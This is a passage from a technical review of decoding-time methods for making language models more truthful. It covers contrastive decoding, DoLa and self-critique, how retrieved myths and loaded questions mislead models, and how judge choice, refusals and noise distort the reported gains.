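Their method, intent-guided decoding, uses the instruction to decide which source to favour, and adjusts for how concentrated each distribution is. It also asks the model the question without the text, using three differently worded prompts. Under the truth instruction, it initially favours the model's knowledge. It can return the model's own answer directly if the three prompts agree closely enough and the ordinary prompt doesn't favour the text's answer.

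On the tests with false texts, correct answers rose from 25.8% to 58.3%, while answers copied from the text fell from 57.9% to 22.5%. Refusals and other answers rose only from 16.3% to 19.2%, so correct answers mostly replaced copied ones. When the text was true, accuracy fell in every model, usually by a few points.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can recover only knowledge the model already has. The method suits the conflict questions because the models could answer many of them without help. A model with a fixed misconception would give the same wrong answer to all three prompts, and the method would count this agreement in favour of that answer.

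### Corrections and myths in retrieved text

None of these decoding experiments used questions chosen because people commonly get them wrong. The closest test of a retrieved correction is TriState-Bench's correction state, where ordinary decoding gave the right answer 82% of the time. In *ClashEval* (2024), when its own answer was wrong and the supplied text was correct, GPT-4o followed the text 90% of the time and kept its own answer 4% of the time. CAD could therefore fix only a modest number of errors.

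A correction may also be harder for a model to use than these test texts, because it usually repeats the myth. ACT Policing's page, for example, mentions the 24-hour wait to reject it. If this raises the probability of "24 hours" proportionally more than that of the correct advice, CAD will amplify the myth. Most of the test texts don't test this risk, because they state one answer as true instead of naming a popular answer and denying it.

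A supplied text that repeats a myth can mislead even a model that knows the fact. In ClashEval, when the model's own answer was right and the text was wrong, GPT-4o gave the text's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) reports the same weakness in the newer GPT-5, which lost 60% to 66% of its correct answers when given a misleading text in three groups of questions about when companies were founded. Neither paper reports a comparison of decoding methods.

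These tests may understate how easily a document can mislead a model by repeating a popular myth. A random replacement in NQ-Swap usually has very little probability before the model sees the document, whereas a myth may already be nearly as probable as the correct answer. A document that repeats the myth then needs to change the odds much less to make the model answer with it.

The myth may also be the model's most likely answer before the page is supplied. TriState-Bench leaves out cases where both the model and the text are wrong, but these could be common for misconceptions, because similar web pages supply both the training data and the retrieved text. If the myth is the most likely answer both with and without the page, it is also the most likely answer in every mixture of the two distributions. Giving the page more than its ordinary weight can help only if the page made the fact more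 likely relative to the myth.

### Questions that assume the myth

A user can introduce a misconception without supplying a document, for example by asking why people have to wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested false claims at five levels, from a neutral question to one that strongly assumes the claim is true. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 15.5% without reasoning, and from 78.8% to 29.6% with a medium amount of reasoning. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examined how wording and the probability of the scenario affect such errors. Neither paper tested the effect of decoding.

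In principle, a contrastive method could compare the user's question with a neutral version. Suppose the model gives the fact a probability of 0.50 and the myth 0.30 when asked the neutral version, and the user's wording reverses these. CAD would amplify the effect of the user's assumption, making the myth even more likely. Giving the user's wording a weight of 0.25 and the neutral wording 0.75 would put the fact ahead again. This approach needs a reliable way to rewrite the question, and it can't help if the model already answers the neutral version with the myth.

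## Controlled tests of whether the gains are real

Most of the published gains from contrastive methods come from base models, and some of those gains are due to refusals or unusual scoring. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Ao Sun, June 2026) tests whether any gains remain on instruction-tuned models under stricter conditions. It covers 15 methods, five models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model makes up facts.

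Some of the methods change only the temperature or top-p. Others are published techniques: DoLa, contrastive decoding, and inference-time intervention, which shifts the model's internal vectors in a direction associated with true answers. Sun also trained three small add-ons, or adapters, and tried several prompts that make the model reason in writing or criticise its first answer. The study has six controls:

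1. Train the adapters on questions from a different benchmark.
2. Use two judge models and several wordings of the judge's instructions.
3. Compare each method with simple changes of temperature and top-p.
4. Check the result on answers of similar length, and on answers that aren't refusals.
5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling the questions 10,000 times.
6. Repeat the evaluation with three random seeds.

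### Results on all 817 questions

Sun tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on all of TruthfulQA with greedy decoding and three alternatives. One alternative was a learned adapter with 2.3 million parameters that corrects the logits of each token. Another was self-critique, in which the model answers, criticises its answer and writes a new one.

| Method | Truthful and informative | Difference from greedy, in points (95% interval) | p-value | Answers improved, worsened |
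|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61.1% | | | |
| Temperature 0.3 | 62.1% | +1.0 (−1.6 to +3.5) | .489 | 61, 53 |
| Learned adapter | 59.1% | −2.0 (−4.9 to +1.1) | .225 | 72, 88 |
| Self-critique | 64.1% | +3.1 (+0.5 to +5.6) | .021 | 68, 43 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the method had no real effect. Only self-critique has a p-value below the usual limit of .05, and that result is borderline because a standard correction for three comparisons lowers the limit to about .017.

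The last column shows that many verdicts can change even when the average changes little. Temperature 0.3 changed the verdict on 114 questions, but the net gain was eight. The adapter changed 160 verdicts, for a net loss of 16. It also changed about 15% of the tokens Sun examined, and more than half of those were function words such as "the". These changes look more like a general disturbance of the wording than a correction of particular facts.

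### What contrast did to the answers

Sun tested DoLa and contrastive decoding on only 100 questions. Subtracting the joint score from the truthful score gives the share of answers that were truthful but uninformative:

| Method | False | Truthful but uninformative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 34% | 7% | 59% |
| DoLa, best setting | 35% | 7% | 58% |
| Contrastive decoding, strength 0.5 | 7% | 36% | 57% |
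| Learned adapter | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| Self-critique | 25% | 4% | 71% |

Contrastive decoding removed most of the false answers, but uninformative answers increased by 29 percentage points and useful correct answers fell by two. The truthfulness score alone would make this look like a large improvement.

Making the contrast stronger made this worse. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 2.0 increased truthfulness from 84% to 93% but reduced informativeness from 76% to 42%. The share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 66% to 40%.

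The 66% at the weakest setting is oddly high. Greedy decoding scored 59–61%, and the paper concludes that no earlier method beats temperature 0.3, which scored 61%. A strength of 0.1 should also change few greedy answers, yet truthfulness was 18 points above the greedy score in the table. Some other difference in set-up, such as the questions or the judge's instructions, may explain this. Comparing the methods on the same questions would show whether a weak contrast helps.

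All seven DoLa settings scored slightly below greedy decoding, at 58–60% against about 61%. Some settings used a fixed early layer and others chose a layer at each token from different ranges, so the choice of layer is unlikely to be the whole problem. Sun reimplemented DoLa because the original code doesn't support Llama 3, and an error in the new version could have hidden a gain.

DoLa also had almost no effect in an independent test on the same model, reported in *DeCoRe* (2024), a paper about another contrastive method. The two DoLa settings gave joint scores of 43.7% and 43.5%, compared with 44.6% for greedy decoding. The refusal rate was about 45% with DoLa and 44% without it.

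Yu and colleagues got a different result with the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Compared with greedy decoding, DoLa lowered truthfulness from 88.9% to 79.1% but raised informativeness from 42.0% to 66.5%. Yu and colleagues multiply the two percentages to get a combined score, which rises from 37.3% to 52.6%. This product isn't a reliable estimate of the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, but that share must have risen, because it was at most 42.0% with greedy decoding and at least 45.6% with DoLa.

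False answers also rose, from 11.1% to 20.9%. DoLa apparently made the model answer more often, both correctly and incorrectly, much as it did with the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA. That may be useful to someone who dislikes refusals, but it isn't evidence that DoLa replaces misconceptions with facts.

### Refusals that count as informative

Even the joint score can include refusals. Yu and colleagues' own method, PruneCD, often makes the model write "I have no comment" and then explain why it is uncertain. They report that PruneCD has the highest joint score because such answers count as both truthful and informative. These explanations can be useful, but they don't necessarily answer the question.

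The DeCoRe results suggest that this can account for an entire gain. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the expert and the 8-billion-parameter version as the amateur, contrastive decoding raised the joint score by ten points. The paper also gives joint scores for the answers that weren't refusals, so it is possible to work out how much of each total came from refusals:

| Share of all questions | Greedy | Contrastive decoding |
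|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative | 66.5% | 76.4% |
| Of these, answers that weren't refusals | 34.9% | 35.0% |
| Of these, refusals | 31.6% | 41.4% |

The numbers of refusals and substantive correct answers barely changed, but the judge marked more of the refusals as informative.

This contrast did raise MC1 from 49.6% to 57.8%. Refusals can't explain that gain. The contrast may have made true options more likely relative to false ones without changing what the model wrote, although a scoring bonus for longer options could also have contributed. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 74.8% to 72.8%, so any benefit did not extend to ordinary recall.

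### How the evaluation moved the adapter's score

Sun uses the learned adapter to show how much a result can depend on the evaluation. The adapter gained 7.5 points over greedy decoding when its training data included TruthfulQA questions. With separate training data, it gained one point on 100 questions but lost two points on the full benchmark.

Overlap between training and test questions could explain the first drop, but the evidence is inconsistent. An overlap of about 27% accompanied the 7.5-point gain in one experiment and a 1.5-point loss in another. Removing the overlap is still sensible, but these experiments don't establish how much overlap affects the gains, and Sun's estimate that it inflates them sixfold is too precise.

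The choice of judge had a larger effect. Sun gave the same answers to different judges:

| Judge | Greedy | Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, default instructions | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| Llama 70B, detailed marking guide | 83% | 80% | −3 |
| Qwen 235B | 70% | 49% | −21 |

Changing only the instructions raised the score for greedy decoding by 24 points, and changing the judge turned a tiny gain into a severe loss. Without human ratings, it is hard to tell which judge was right, and a one-point difference under any of these judges means very little.

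Length and refusals mattered less. When Sun compared answers of similar length, the adapter's one-point gain fell to half a point. Among answers that weren't refusals, the gain became a loss of 2.2 points.

*DeCoRe* warns that leaving out refusals can mislead, because each method is then scored on a different set of questions. Suppose greedy decoding answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A more cautious method refuses 20 of them, including 15 that greedy decoding got wrong, and gives the same answers to the rest. It scores 55 out of 80, or 69%, although it has corrected no wrong answers and lost five correct ones.

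The last problem is random noise. Scores varied by about 1.3 points between random seeds, which is more than the gain from temperature 0.3. Sun estimates that the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.8 points. The paper gives this limit for 817 questions in one place and for 200 in another, but the confidence intervals fit 817 better. If 817 is correct, the limit would be about 10 points for 200 questions and 14 for 100, because precision improves with the square root of the number of questions.

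The small losses for DoLa and contrastive decoding are therefore not evidence of harm. They make a very large gain unlikely for this model, but a real improvement of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Written reasoning

Asking the model to reason in writing before it answered had a much larger effect than changing the decoding. Sun compared several prompts on 200 TruthfulQA questions, again with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

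| Prompt | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 61.0% |
| Reason, then answer | 73.0% |
| Reason briefly, then answer in one or two sentences | 75.0% |
| Answer, criticise the answer, then revise it | 73.5% |
| Answer, then rewrite without criticism | 73.5% |
| Answer, then explain | 59.5% |

The gain did not come from longer answers. The brief version scored 14 points higher than direct answers, though it averaged 245 characters and they averaged 554. Explaining an answer afterwards didn't help, which makes sense because the model has already chosen its answer by then. Reasoning written beforehand becomes part of the text the model uses to predict its answer, so it can change the log-odds between the misconception and the fact.

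These 200 questions may overstate the gain. Criticising and revising produced a net improvement of 25 answers on them, or 12.5 points. Self-critique produced the same net improvement on all 817 questions, which is only about 3 points. If the prompts and scoring were the same, there was no net improvement on the other 617 questions. Sun doesn't report full-benchmark results for reasoning before the answer, so that method's 12-point gain might also be smaller there.

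Results on the other benchmarks make a real benefit more plausible:

| Model and benchmark | Greedy | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HaluEval QA | 36.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HaluEval QA | 39.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 62.8% | 78.8% |

The exception is Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, where reasoning made no clear difference. Its direct answers were already better than Llama's answers with reasoning, so there may have been fewer errors reasoning could fix. But self-critique raised the same model's score to 82.0%, so some room for improvement remained. All these models date from 2024, and the size of the effect may well differ in current ones.

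Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions at different reasoning lengths. For most models, longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy barely changed. This is consistent with Sun's result, because some reasoning can be better than none even if extra reasoning adds little.

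### Removing the contrast from contrastive decoding

Another kind of control removes only the part of a method that is supposed to produce the gains. Two studies did this for contrastive decoding in models that take both images and text. They looked at errors in which a model says an object is in an image when it isn't, so they are evidence about how contrastive decoding works, not about popular misconceptions.

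The contrastive methods in these studies use the same model as both expert and amateur, but give the amateur a worse input. One adds noise to the image, another adds a misleading instruction, and a third keeps only the least informative parts of the image. The worse input is meant to make the amateur rely on what usually appears in such scenes, so that subtracting its scores removes this bias.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested contrastive decoding on yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It mostly changed answers from "No" to "Yes". On one set of questions, where LLaVA-1.5 7B said "No" too often, this raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% with the noisy-image method. On another set, where the model already said "Yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

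Yin and colleagues then tried two crude substitutes on the first set. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave 87.6%. Changing the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities were close gave 89.6%, which beat the contrastive method. Neither substitute uses new information about the image.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, replaced the contrast with a constant. In the notation used earlier, contrastive decoding adds β × (expert log-odds − amateur log-odds) to the expert's log-odds. If the contrast identifies errors, this amount should differ between right and wrong answers. Bendre and colleagues instead added the same amount to the log-odds of "Yes" on every question:

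| Method for LLaVA-1.5 7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 85.49% |
| Noisy-image contrast | 85.04% |
| The average shift from that contrast, on every question | 86.48% |
| Best constant shift | 86.86% |

The best constant has an unfair advantage, since the researchers chose it using the same questions on which they scored it. The average shift is a better control because it keeps the overall push towards "Yes" but removes everything specific to a question. Accuracy went up with this control, and it also went up for the method that removes parts of the image. For the misleading instruction, removing the variation lowered accuracy by only 0.11 points.

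Both studies also tested the plausibility constraint without any contrast. Yin and colleagues give an example in which the model assigns 91.2% to the correct "No" and 8.8% to "Yes", so sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. The constraint's usual cut-off is 9.12% here, which rules out "Yes", so sampling always answers "No", just as greedy decoding would.

Bendre and colleagues found a similar effect in image captions. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image:

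| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Noisy-image contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Reduced-image contrast | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint without contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models, and the constraint alone closed most of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding on two of them. Bendre and colleagues therefore attribute the captioning gains to sampling becoming more like greedy decoding. Reduced-image contrast did slightly better than the constraint alone on LLaVA-1.5, but the difference of 1.6 points could be chance, since the test used only 500 images.

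In the last control, they kept the constraint and replaced the contrast with random numbers that had the same average and spread. On LLaVA-1.5, the change reduced the error rate from 57.2% to 51.4% for the noisy-image method. For the reduced-image method, the two rates were almost equal, at 51.8% and 51.5%. The contrast was therefore no better than random numbers in these tests.

The sampling explanation can't account for every gain in text. If a model already uses greedy decoding, the constraint alone changes nothing, because the most probable token always passes it, so changes in DoLa's greedy answers on TruthfulQA must have another source. O'Brien and Lewis's voting test also showed that contrast can help more than the constraint alone when a model reasons in writing, even if it added nothing useful to these image tasks.

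The constant shift could serve as a control for testing whether contrastive decoding corrects misconceptions or mainly makes refusals more likely. Without contrastive decoding, a researcher could raise the refusal's score by the same amount on every question until both methods refuse equally often. Any extra correct answers from contrastive decoding would then be harder to attribute to more frequent refusals. None of these studies ran that test on TruthfulQA.

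### Counting which answers change

A claim that a decoding method makes a model more truthful needs a count of what happened to each answer. For this purpose, an answer can be the fact, the misconception, a refusal or some other error. Suppose four methods change the answers to 100 questions in different ways:

| What changes | Truthful answers | Correct answers | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
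| 10 misconceptions become facts | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| 10 misconceptions become refusals | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| 10 misconceptions become other errors | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 20 misconceptions become facts, and 10 facts become misconceptions | +10 | +10 | −10 |

All four methods reduce misconceptions by the same amount, but only the first and last give more correct answers. Those two have identical totals, even though the last also introduces ten misconceptions. Yin and colleagues ask researchers to report such damage to correct answers. Sun's counts of improved and worsened answers partly do this, but they don't distinguish a misconception from a refusal or an irrelevant reply.

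Zhao and colleagues have already run part of this test for longer reasoning. Their prompt told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. With more reasoning, Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but 93.1% of the answers that stopped being wrong had become refusals. The model gpt-oss-20b made more errors, and 95.0% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined. Both changes in error rate mostly reflected a change in how cautious the model was.

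Their questions weren't chosen for popular misconceptions, and their labels group all wrong answers together. TruthfulQA's lists of false answers could be used to count particular wrong answers separately, although a judge would still need to check answers worded differently from those listed. A refusal followed by an explanation should count as a refusal unless it also gives the correct answer.

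With sampling, two runs of the same method can give different answers, so researchers should compare repeated runs of the baseline to see how many answers change by chance, then compare the new method with that number. They should also include ordinary questions that the model usually gets right, because a test made up of misconceptions offers few chances to see correct answers turn into errors. A method passes if it turns clearly more misconceptions into correct answers than correct answers into misconceptions, refusals or other errors.
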